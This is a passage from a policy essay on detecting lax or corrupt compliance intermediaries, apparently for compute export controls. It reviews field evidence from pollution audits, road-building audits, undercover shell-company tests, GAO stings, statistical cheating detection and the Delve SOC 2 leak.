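The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, flat central pay and backchecks all began together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still sell a favorable report. Without random assignment, plants could go on hiring auditors known to be lenient. At the old price, even a randomly chosen auditor could not afford to take the samples.

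The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the results. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the ordinary market did, but real measurements added an estimated 26,000 rupees to their costs. On average, an auditor would have made more by taking the fee and measuring nothing if nobody checked.

Separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further. Reported pollution at plants under the reforms fell during the first year, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. The comparison group showed no such jump. But the bonus was not assigned at random, and other things changed at about the same time. The auditors had seen their first-year readings scored with the new formula, and the number of audit firms working under the reforms grew from 18 to 27. The colleges had also made no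 backchecks in the comparison group during the first year, so the jump shows that readings rose but is only indirect evidence that they became more accurate.

During the surprise visits to ordinary plants, auditors who had recently had a client backchecked reported more accurately at other ordinary plants, apparently because they realized they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

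About five percentage points of false compliance remained after all four changes, and the averages do not show whether this came from carelessness or a few sold reports. There is a possible sign of selling in the same market. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors did good work despite the poor general standard, and suggested that they used their reputations to protect selected clients from the regulator. Plants with better auditors received fewer costly penalties, although this may also be because cleaner plants preferred better auditors. If the suggestion is right, these auditors resemble the corrupt intermediary that vets nearly everyone properly, and a bonus for average accuracy would reward them.

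### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a road with public money, typically as part of a project worth about $8,900. The chance of a government audit was normally 4 percent. Olken arranged for officials in 283 of the villages to be told before construction that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

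To measure theft, a separate team of engineers dug ten small holes in each road, estimated the sand, rock and gravel in it, and collected local prices and wages. They compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much goes missing when nobody steals.

About 28 percent of road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages that were. One version of the analysis reduces the difference from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, which chance could explain, but when culverts, retaining walls and other small works are included, the estimate stays at about nine points in every version. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because the engineers measured the roads before the final round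 of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit.

Almost a fifth of the money disappeared even when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors reported faults in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, and these are poor evidence for a prosecution. The chance of proof and punishment, which is what matters in deterrence theory, remained low. Missing spending fell to an estimated 6 percent where the village head faced an election within two years, because voters could punish the head without the standard of proof that a court needs.

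The engineers' survey also provided a check on the auditors, whose agency many people considered corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center at MIT. Villages that got good paperwork scores from the auditors had less money missing. The auditors' scores for the road's condition had no clear relation to theft, perhaps because a decent surface can hide a thin layer of rock.

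Some favoritism probably moved to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, when only 30 percent of all households had such work. Olken considers it possible that officials trusted their relatives to work harder, but finds more support for nepotism. An intermediary that expects its documents to be rechecked might similarly favor a client in other ways, such as coaching it on which documents will pass.

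Olken separately tried to get villagers to monitor the money by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. On average, this had little effect on theft. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the invitations had a large effect in villages that had not been promised an audit, but no effect in villages that had. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they believe the government will do it. If so, a government that starts rechecking intermediaries should make sure that compute providers keep asking questions of their own.

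### Random assignment without the rest

A reform in Italy gives some evidence about the effect of random assignment alone. Italian mayors chose the auditors of their towns' accounts until a 2011 law required a random draw. The law was part of a larger austerity package, but according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the rest of the package applied at once, while the draw began in each town only when the current auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

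In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that the switch to randomly drawn auditors led to lasting improvements in budget surpluses and debt repayment, mostly because towns raised more in taxes. The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. They were also larger where auditors had more expertise, which suggests a possible drawback, since an auditor drawn at random may be more independent but know less about the job. The study is not a randomized trial of the reform, and it measures the health of town budgets rather than the accuracy of audit reports. Still, it suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party can help even without backchecks or new pay.

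Gujarat adopted much of the tested package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, reports that in 2012 the pollution board approved random allocation of auditors, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and put them into practice in January 2015. India's national government issued its Environment Audit Rules on August 29, 2025. These also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a digest for civil service candidates. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. On December 30, 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still naming eligible bidders for the agency that will certify and supervise the auditors.

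### From chimneys to customer files

Random assignment of auditors and payment from a central pool would be fairly easy to copy for compute customers, because neither requires anyone to examine more files. A flat levy on customers could fund the pool. However, customers could no longer choose who sees their papers, and might be assigned a firm that also works for a rival. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors, and suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

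Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy, because violations were common in Gujarat and are probably rare among compute customers. In the earlier example, 50 of the intermediary's 10,000 customers should fail, so a firm that passed everyone without looking would still be right 99.5 percent of the time. If an outside body rechecked 20 percent of the passes and made no mistakes, it would find about eight false passes at the lax firm, two at the corrupt one and one at the careful one. A bonus based on these rechecks could reward the careful firm over the lax one, but hardly over the corrupt one.

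Backchecks raise a confidentiality problem that Gujarat did not have. A technician who takes a second sample from a chimney learns how dirty the smoke is, which the plant has to report anyway. Someone who repeats a customer check has to reread the ownership papers and contracts or ask the customer for them again. At a backcheck rate of 20 percent, a second organization would see the records of about 2,000 of the 10,000 customers.

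The regulator need not see the files. After the first year in Gujarat, the pollution board received only summaries of the auditors' accuracy, without the details it would have needed to penalize particular plants. A government could have an outside firm recheck the files and report only how often it disagreed with the intermediary. The government would then also depend on that firm's honesty. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat the backcheckers might in time have begun to collude with the auditors.

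## Covert tests with invented customers

A covert test uses an invented customer, so it doesn't show a real customer's papers to a second reader, as a backcheck does. The regulator might send the intermediary a company that ought to fail, perhaps because a blacklisted firm secretly owns it. If the intermediary approves the company, the regulator knows from that answer alone, without opening a file, that the intermediary made a mistake.

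Covert tests also need far less work than rechecks to find a lax intermediary. In the earlier example, 299 rechecks had a 70 percent chance of exposing the lax intermediary. That intermediary lets through 80 percent of ineligible customers, so a single invented customer has an 80 percent chance of exposing a mistake, provided that it is about as hard to detect as real ineligible customers are.

### Twenty-one invented consultants

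The largest covert tests of customer checks have dealt with shell companies, which do no business but can hold bank accounts and property. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets rules against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find the real owner of any company. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up shell companies, which must ask customers for certified identity documents. These firms vet customers much as a vetting intermediary does, but they have more reason to approve them because they also sell the shell companies.

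In the early 2010s, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these firms by email. *Global Shell Games* reports that they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially and asked which identity documents the firm needed. Asking for confidentiality was within the rules, but a firm broke them if it was willing to go ahead without proper identification.

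The researchers varied the emails at random. In the low-risk comparison version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other consultants came from corruption-prone countries and worked in government procurement, or came from countries associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some offered extra money for confidentiality, and some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them.

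*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Zimmerman) reports that 48 percent of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. But most firms never replied, and the result depends heavily on how one counts them. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) counts 7,146 approaches, of which 4,365 got no reply, 747 were refused, 1,418 led to a request for some kind of identification, and 616 led to an offer of a company with no identification. The offers make up 9 percent of the approaches, 22 percent of the replies and 30 percent of the cases in which a firm was willing to do business. A regulator can avoid this ambiguity by requiring intermediaries to give every applicant a yes or a no.

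The next table uses Zimmerman's figures for firms outside the United States.

| Firm's response | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk | Extra payment offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no identification | 9 percent | 9 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| Asked for identification, but not certified | 16 percent | 14 percent | 11 percent | 18 percent |
| Asked for certified identification | 19 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent | 14 percent |
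| Refused | 11 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Did not reply | 45 percent | 54 percent | 58 percent | 50 percent |

When the customer looked corrupt, more firms stayed silent and fewer asked for certified papers, but just as many offered a company with no questions asked. Findley and colleagues suspect that law-abiding firms drop out when a customer looks risky, while the others still do business. If compute customers can choose among several intermediaries, a front company may likewise end up with the least careful one after the careful ones turn it away. The terrorism profile did reduce outright violations. Mentioning international law had no significant effect on how many firms complied.

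Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would, on average, have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens, but only about 12 in developing countries and 10 in rich OECD countries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues note that tax havens had tightened their laws under heavy pressure from abroad, and by 2010 often had stricter rules on paper than the countries applying the pressure.

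Official ratings would not have revealed much of this. The FATF grades countries using questionnaires, site visits and discussions. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the FATF's grades on three relevant rules with how firms in each country responded to invented customers. Grades on two of the rules did not significantly predict the firms' behavior, and grades on the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation. A regulator that judges an intermediary by its written procedures could be similarly misled.

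The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. This time, 10 percent of approaches led to an offer with no identification, compared with 8.7 percent in the first round, and requests for certified papers fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds covered different pools of firms, so Findley, Gullo and colleagues are cautious about saying things got worse, but they see no sign of improvement. Nobody punished the firms that failed the first round, because the researchers kept their names secret. A regulator that wants covert tests to deter lax checks as well as measure them will have to attach consequences to the results.

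### Real shell companies and real banks

Banks face closer supervision and much larger fines than company-formation firms. To test them, the same three researchers legally set up companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea and the British Virgin Islands, then asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for these companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021) reports 15,563 emails, of which 22.7 percent got a reply. The researchers had earlier sent the same banks a harmless question, and about 75 percent ignored that too, so most of the missing replies probably had nothing to do with risk.

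The customer's risk profile made little difference to what the banks did, and its wealth made no significant difference, although stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. The banks reacted most to customers who insisted on secrecy or whose company was in Pakistan, a location chosen to signal a risk of terrorist financing. More banks turned these customers away, but they did not ask for more proof of identity, even though the international rules intend them to do so when the risk is higher.

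Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest in *Banking bad?* (2024) that banks may simply be following routines. If vetting firms do the same, a regulator may not need many tests, because an invented customer that passes because of a gap in the checklist probably shows how real ones pass too.

About a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the owner's, so the passport of whoever wrote the email would have been enough. *Global Shell Games* opens with a case that shows the danger. In December 2009, Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired the plane had a single director, Lu Zhang, who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland and signed company papers for $15 each. She apparently knew nothing about the weapons. Her passport would have passed any authenticity check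 but would not have identified the owner. Test customers for an intermediary should therefore include some whose papers are genuine but belong to someone other than the owner.

### Undercover applications to government programs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has used invented applicants to test the government's own checks. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers and applied to a federal program that labels energy-efficient products. The program accepted all four as partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 nonexistent products. The program certified 15, including an alarm clock that ran on gasoline and a computer monitor that it approved within 30 minutes. It rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

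Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The program rejected two of these, a light bulb and a fan, because the designated outside bodies had not vouched for them. For the third, an air cleaner, officials asked whether it met a safety standard and accepted a yes by email. The picture on the invented company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. The program did not respond to the fourth application. A vetting firm could also seek confirmation from somebody other than the applicant by checking a document with whoever issued it.

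Officials replied that other controls, such as tests of products already on sale, came later. GAO had not tested those controls, so its results cover only the initial certification. Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble* reports that one official also argued that the fake certifications posed no problem for consumers because the products didn't exist. That is true, but a real manufacturer could have submitted the same forms.

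In *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, Bagdoyan (2025) told Congress about a more recent GAO test, in which the federal marketplace approved subsidized health insurance for all four fictitious applicants submitted in October 2024. Of the 20 fictitious applicants GAO used for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, and their subsidies cost more than $10,000 a month. In some of the 2024 cases, the marketplace asked for documents to support the applicant's Social Security number, citizenship or income, but granted coverage even though the investigators sent nothing. An inspector who checked only whether the marketplace requested documents would have missed that it covered applicants who never sent them. GAO's tests for 2014 through 2016 had produced similar results.

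### What a few dozen tests can measure

If m out of n invented customers who should fail receive a pass, the estimated miss rate is m/n. With four passes in 40 tests, it is 10 percent. Chance could easily have made the number of passes higher or lower, so the regulator should also calculate a range. The upper end of a 95 percent range is the miss rate at which four or fewer passes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which four or more would happen that rarely.

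| Passes given to customers who should fail | Estimated miss rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0 percent | 0 to 9 percent |
| 4 of 40 | 10 percent | 3 to 24 percent |
| 32 of 40 | 80 percent | 64 to 91 percent |
| 15 of 20 (Energy Star) | 75 percent | 51 to 91 percent |

These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough to separate a careful intermediary from a very lax one. Suppose the careful one misses 10 percent of ineligible customers and the lax one misses 80 percent. The regulator sends each intermediary ten ineligible invented customers and calls it lax if it accepts five or more. This test will wrongly label the careful intermediary lax less than 0.2 percent of the time and overlook the lax one about 0.6 percent of the time. Smaller differences take many more tests to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of telling an intermediary that misses 10 percent from one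 that misses 20 percent, the regulator would need to test each about 200 times.

The range accounts only for chance and assumes that the tests are independent. The Energy Star products came from just four invented companies, so if the program had looked into one of those companies, several products might have failed together. And if all 40 invented customers hide their owner in the same way, the result measures only how well the intermediary detects that one method. A regulator should use several kinds of customer and report the results for each, but it still can't calculate the miss rate for real customers unless it knows which methods they use and how often. Bagdoyan similarly warns that the results of GAO's insurance tests illustrate possible weaknesses but "cannot be generalized" to everyone enrolled.

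### Customers who should pass

An intermediary that refuses everyone would get a perfect score on invented customers who ought to fail, so refusals and unanswered emails can hide poor checking. In the shell-company experiments, American firms ignored 78 percent of the emails, and a customer would have needed about 11 approaches to find one willing to sell an untraceable company, close to the world average. But of the 660 American replies, 274, or 42 percent, offered a company without requiring identification.

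The regulator therefore also has to send in invented customers who are eligible. A simple score is the percentage of ineligible customers the intermediary refuses minus the percentage of eligible ones it refuses. A firm that refuses everybody scores zero, and a firm that decides by coin toss scores zero on average. A firm that refuses 90 percent of ineligible customers and 1 percent of eligible ones scores 89 points. A regulator that cares more about false passes than about lost business can give false passes more weight.

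Covert tests are poor at measuring rare wrongful refusals. If an intermediary wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate customers, 40 tests have only a one-in-three chance of showing even one such case. But real customers who are wrongly refused have a reason to complain, whereas nobody complains about a false pass. A regulator could therefore learn much of what it needs to know about wrongful refusals from an appeals process, and reserve its legitimate test customers for the kinds of applicant least likely to appeal, such as small foreign firms.

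### Recognized tests and thin histories

The scores mean little if the intermediary can tell which customers are fake. In tests of banks and company-formation firms, researchers reduced this risk by waiting at least three months before approaching the same firm again. Avoiding detection was probably easier with thousands of firms receiving ordinary inquiries than it would be with compute customers. Few companies rent thousands of advanced chips at once, and one that nobody in the industry had heard of would attract attention. Covert tests therefore suit smaller accounts better, and the regulator can recheck the few very large customers directly.

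Invented firms also lack the tax returns, former employees and old invoices that real ones accumulate. An intermediary that passes a company with almost no history would probably pass a well-prepared front as well. But a low miss rate on such crude tests is only weak evidence that an intermediary is good, because it may have noticed only the missing history and might still pass a front with ten years of genuine trade.

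Better tests are slow to prepare. The bank experiment used real companies, and the turnover they reported came from the research grants of their owner, one of the researchers. After two years, the team was still trying to finish registering one company in Pakistan. If an intermediary accepts only ownership records digitally signed by a company register, the regulator must either set up real companies or get the register to cooperate, and each official who helps could warn the intermediary.

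### Permission to deceive

A private tester may break the law by lying. Findley and colleagues point out that a false written statement to a bank can be fraud, so they included only true statements in their emails to banks, although they did not mention that the inquiry was for research. They planned to use invented identities only with company-formation firms (*A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, 2020). GAO's investigators, by contrast, work for the government and follow professional standards for federal investigations. A regulator that hired a contractor to submit false ownership papers would need a statute or other clear authority to protect the contractor, and testing an intermediary abroad might also require the consent of the government there.

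A regulator could make part of this easier by requiring every intermediary to agree, as a condition of its license, that some of its customers will be fake. The intermediary would then know that it will be tested, but not which customers are fake. Its agreement would not cover the company registers, banks and compute providers that the test customer might also have to mislead.

Covert tests also take up firms' time. Allred and colleagues estimate that firms spent five to ten minutes answering each of their emails, and argue that the value of the findings justified this. Vetting a company properly takes far longer, so the regulator should at least have its invented customers pay the usual fee.

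### Passes for sale

Covert tests are much less useful against a corrupt intermediary, because it treats an invented customer who offers no bribe like any other stranger. The careful and corrupt intermediaries in the earlier example would each let through about four of 40 invented customers, and even a thousand tests would not distinguish them.

The regulator could have its invented customers offer money. The nearest evidence is how company-formation firms responded when some of the consultants offered to pay extra. The offer made firms somewhat less strict. Outside the United States, the share that asked for certified identification fell from 19 to 14 percent. But the share that offered a company without asking for any identification did not rise; it was 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for the low-risk customer, a difference that may be due to chance. A hint of extra money in a stranger's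 email is much less tempting than a $2 million bribe, so the result is weak evidence of how an intermediary would respond to a serious offer.

An intermediary can also easily refuse a serious bribe offer from a stranger. Tirole's work on collusion suggests that secret favors depend on long relationships. An intermediary that sells passes only to clients it has known for years could turn down the invented customer's bribe, report it to the authorities and look exceptionally honest. For the intermediary to consider the offer, the regulator might have to keep an invented customer in business for years or persuade one of the intermediary's real clients to cooperate.

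## What the pattern of conclusions alone can reveal

A regulator can also look for patterns in the conclusions it already receives. This costs little, and the regulator doesn't have to invent customers or show anyone's documents to a new reader. Economists have found dishonest examiners this way in schools and vehicle inspection stations, although they usually had much more information than a yes or no.

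### Five hundred passes in a row

Suppose that intermediaries generally refuse 2 percent of their customers, and that one of them passes 500 out of 500. If it has the same mix of customers as its peers and is just as strict, the chance of this happening is

0.98^500 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 24,000. A small intermediary is harder to judge. One with 50 customers would honestly pass them all 36 percent of the time, and it takes 149 passes in a row for the chance to fall below 5 percent.

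The result depends heavily on the mix of customers. If the intermediary mainly vets universities and hospitals, and an honest firm would refuse only 0.5 percent of those, the chance of 500 straight passes is about 1 in 12.

*Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) analyzed more than three million vehicle emissions tests from 2003 and 2004 in a large northern US state. Private garages did the testing, and a garage that passed a dirty car could hope to keep its owner as a repair customer. Because some garages see older cars than others, Pierce and Snyder adjusted each garage's pass rate for the make, model, age and mileage of its cars, as well as the month and the area. For part of the analysis, they also adjusted for differences in testing equipment by comparing readings from nearly new cars, which almost always pass, so there is little reason to fake their results.

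Even honest garages' pass rates would differ somewhat by chance. To measure this, Pierce and Snyder shuffled the tests among the garages 25 times, and the real pass rates varied more than the shuffled ones every time. They also report that a third of the garages fell more than one standard deviation from the average of the shuffled rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 32 percent of a normal distribution lies that far from the average.

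Employers seem to influence how often inspectors pass vehicles. Pierce and Snyder followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage. When an inspector moved to a garage whose pass rate was ten percentage points higher, the inspector's own rate rose by about 1.8 points. This suggests that a regulator should keep statistics on vetting firms as well as on individual analysts, though it doesn't prove that the employer caused the change, because the inspectors chose where to work.

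A change in the rules provides another test. In a separate paper, Pierce and Snyder found that when the state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which legitimate repairs could not explain. An addition to the trade blacklist could provide the same test for compute customers. If the government blacklists a company with many affiliates, intermediaries with similar customers should all start to withdraw some passes, and the regulator can look more closely at any that withdraws none.

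### Making the mixes comparable

A regulator can adjust statistically only for the differences between intermediaries' customers that it can see, and a bare yes or no doesn't describe the customer. Random assignment, which the Gujarat trial used to stop factories from choosing lenient auditors, also solves this problem. If a lottery decides which intermediary vets which customer, each intermediary gets roughly the same mix of universities, startups and front companies.

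The regulator then no longer needs to know how many customers are ineligible. In the earlier example, a careful intermediary refused 45 of its 10,000 customers and a lax one refused 10. If most intermediaries report about 45 refusals and a lottery assigns customers, a careful intermediary would report 10 or fewer less than one time in a billion. Even if every intermediary also wrongly refuses 1 percent of eligible customers, the careful one refuses about 145 in total and the lax one about 110. A careful intermediary would refuse 110 or fewer only about 0.2 percent of the time.

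The corrupt intermediary, with about 40 refusals, still escapes, since a careful firm would report 40 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Comparison with peers also fails if the peers are lax. Pierce and Snyder believe that the average garage in their data committed minor to moderate fraud, and that many of the garages with unusually low pass rates were obeying the law. A regulator that investigated every outlier could be burdening the only careful intermediary in the market. The regulator needs some rechecks or covert tests to find out how strict the average firm is.

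### Customers who try again elsewhere

Where customers can choose their examiner, regulators can learn from whether they return after failing. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with an increase of about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points in a facility's pass rate, depending on the statistical adjustments. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to at least one fewer failure in every 100. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, were not more lenient when they had more facilities nearby.

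For an intermediary, the useful measure is how often it passes customers whom another firm has refused. If most firms pass 30 percent of such customers and one passes 80 percent, the regulator has a good reason to recheck that firm's files. This comparison is less sensitive to differences in the firms' mix of customers, because every customer in it has already failed once. Some will have corrected their paperwork since, but that should be true at every firm.

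Passes on a second attempt may also deserve more rechecks. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012) cites a study of cars in Phoenix that had passed an official test. Of the cars that passed on the first attempt, 8 percent would have failed an immediate retest, compared with 32 percent of those that failed first and then passed.

To follow customers between intermediaries, the regulator needs to recognize the same customer at each one without learning its name. Intermediaries could replace each company's registration number with a code computed using a secret key that they share and the regulator doesn't have. If they used an ordinary hash, the regulator could easily identify customers by hashing the public registration numbers and comparing the results. A customer could still avoid detection by setting up a new company and applying again through that.

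Second applications also help expose an intermediary that refuses harmless customers to raise its refusal count, such as the lax firm that turns away 35 harmless small customers to reach a total of 45. If all the refused customers then applied to a careful intermediary, it would pass about 80 percent of those the lax firm had refused, but only about 10 percent of those another careful firm had refused. If every firm also wrongly refuses 1 percent of eligible customers, the gap narrows, with pass rates of 93 percent for the lax firm's refusals and 71 percent for the careful firm's. But many small customers may give up instead of applying again, so it would be better for the regulator to send a random sample of refusals to a second intermediary.

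An intermediary might also profit from refusing good customers. Pierce and Snyder note that some garages may fail clean cars to sell repairs, and a vetting firm that charged for help with paperwork would have the same incentive.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Regulators can learn much more when the data include how each result came about. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) draws on every answer that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. Low scores could put a school on probation or force a child to repeat a year, which gave some teachers a reason to change their pupils' answers.

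Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of this. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils do not retain knowledge that they never had. For each class, they calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where the rank runs from 0 for the smallest gain among comparable classes to 1 for the largest.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

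- an unlikely block of identical answers from several pupils
- answers that were unusually similar across the whole test
- answers that were very similar on some questions but not on others
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

In most classes, suspicious answers had little to do with a sharp rise and fall in scores. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with such a rise and fall was much higher. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year. When they applied the same method to imaginary classes of shuffled pupils, they found no cheating.

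Jacob and Levitt's method missed most small-scale cheating. They tested it by altering real answer sheets. It detected only 4 percent of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60 percent when they corrected six answers for half the class. An intermediary that sells five passes among 10,000 customers changes a far smaller share of its results than either simulation did.

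In 2002, the school district let the two economists choose classes to retest. Special staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports on 117 retested classrooms, including 41 that the economists did not suspect. The table shows the results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

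| Classrooms | Reading gain over the year before the retest | Change in reading on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random selection (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison classes rule out the simplest innocent explanation, that pupils tried less hard because the second test didn't count. The method also cleared some good teachers, whose classes had large gains and kept them. The results in math were similar but less clear.

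Statistics made the retests much more productive. Jacob and Levitt had estimated that about 200 of almost 7,000 classrooms cheated each year, so a random choice of 117 would have included only three or four. On their list, 29 classrooms lost more than a year's progress on average when retested, and the district investigated all of them. The city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

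The retests also showed which warning signs were useful. Classes in the top 1 percent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 more points than others. Those in the top 1 percent for identical blocks of answers lost only about 3 more, although such blocks look much more damning. A regulator should therefore recheck some files before deciding how much weight to give each sign.

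### Borrowed exhaust in Mexico City

Oliva examined 2003 smog-test records for 1.6 million vehicles in Mexico City. The testing computers recorded the exhaust readings directly, so a technician could not type in a low number. According to mechanics, a technician who took a bribe would test a clean "donor" car and record its readings under the dirty car's registration.

This is detectable because two tests of the same car give more similar readings than tests of two different cars. Oliva checked whether each reading was unusually close to the previous one in the same lane, after adjusting for the car's age, size and mileage, the time of the test, the equipment and the readings in neighboring lanes. Oliva found evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centers, while chance alone would have flagged about four. Readings were also more alike when the tests were less than five minutes apart than when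 they were 15 to 20 minutes apart, as the donor-car explanation predicts.

This test can identify a center that cheats, but not the cars whose owners paid bribes. To estimate how many owners paid, Oliva used the centers with little sign of cheating to predict how often each kind of car would pass without cheating, then modeled what owners would do at the other centers. Oliva estimated that at least 9.6 percent of owners of old cars paid bribes of about $20 each. Undercover newspaper reporters had also found bribery in 2002, when six of seven centers gave them a certificate for a dirty car in return for a tip.

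Passes and fails alone could not have revealed this, since two passes in a row are normal. It also helped that the computer took the readings, because a technician who could type in any number would not have needed a donor car.

Cheaters adapt to such checks. Before 2003, a common trick in Mexico City was to tamper with the engine. The authorities began checking additional gases in 2002 and saw fewer signs of tampering, but donor cars were in wide use by 2003. In 2016, officials announced that inspectors would read newer cars' onboard computers instead of measuring their exhaust, and that a central system would monitor the tests of older cars (AFP, *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution*, 2016). But testers can cheat the onboard computer check too. Bennett and colleagues mention an Atlanta case in which testers passed 1,400 deficient vehicles in five months by plugging the equipment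 into other cars.

### The leaked Delve reports

The wording of a report can reveal that its examiner was careless. A recent example involves Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects data. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous customer accused Delve in March 2026 of fabricating evidence and sending clients to audit firms that approved its reports without real checks.

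In *Delve*, the customer deepdelver (2026) analyzed a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same odd sentence about security software in 493 of them. Those reports weren't necessarily identical otherwise, and honest auditors also reuse standard wording, but the test results are harder to explain. For 259 of the reports, the auditor had to test each security measure over several months. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all left out the same word in that sentence.

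All 259 reports stated that the company had no security breaches, made no significant changes to people or their roles, and lost no customers. As deepdelver concedes, it is possible that none of these companies had a breach. But if each company had just a 1 in 20 chance of making a significant staff change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 1 in 590,000.

Delve had claimed that "no two audit reports are the same". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports. The company has denied generating reports, according to the business website Development Corporate. Some of the leaked files were drafts, and deepdelver says that Delve told one client that a draft was only a starting point. But deepdelver compared drafts with finished reports and found the same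 text in both.

Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, reportedly asked the company to leave its startup program, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Neither event establishes that the compliance reports were false.

If the audit firms had sent a regulator only their conclusions, the regulator would have seen 259 yeses and no repeated sentences or missing words. Only the pass rate would have looked odd. Deepdelver recalls hearing that Delve had never failed an audit, but a perfect record is suspicious only if honest auditors fail a fair number of similar companies.

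A regulator could look for copied text without reading the files. A program would compare them on the intermediary's premises and report only how many sentences they share. This would catch a firm that carelessly reuses one template, but a firm that wanted to hide the copying could have a language model reword every file at almost no cost.

### Extra fields to ask for

Between a bare yes and a full report, there is room for a few extra facts that reveal little about the customer. The regulator could ask for these with each conclusion:

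| Field | Pattern that would justify a recheck | How an intermediary could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the file | Far fewer hours than peers, or the same figure on every file | Enter a plausible number |
| Time of application and of decision | Dozens of approvals a few minutes apart | Hold back finished decisions |
| Escalation to a senior reviewer | No escalations in hundreds of cases | Escalate some easy cases |
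| Number of requests for more documents | Complex companies that pass without a single question | Send pointless requests |
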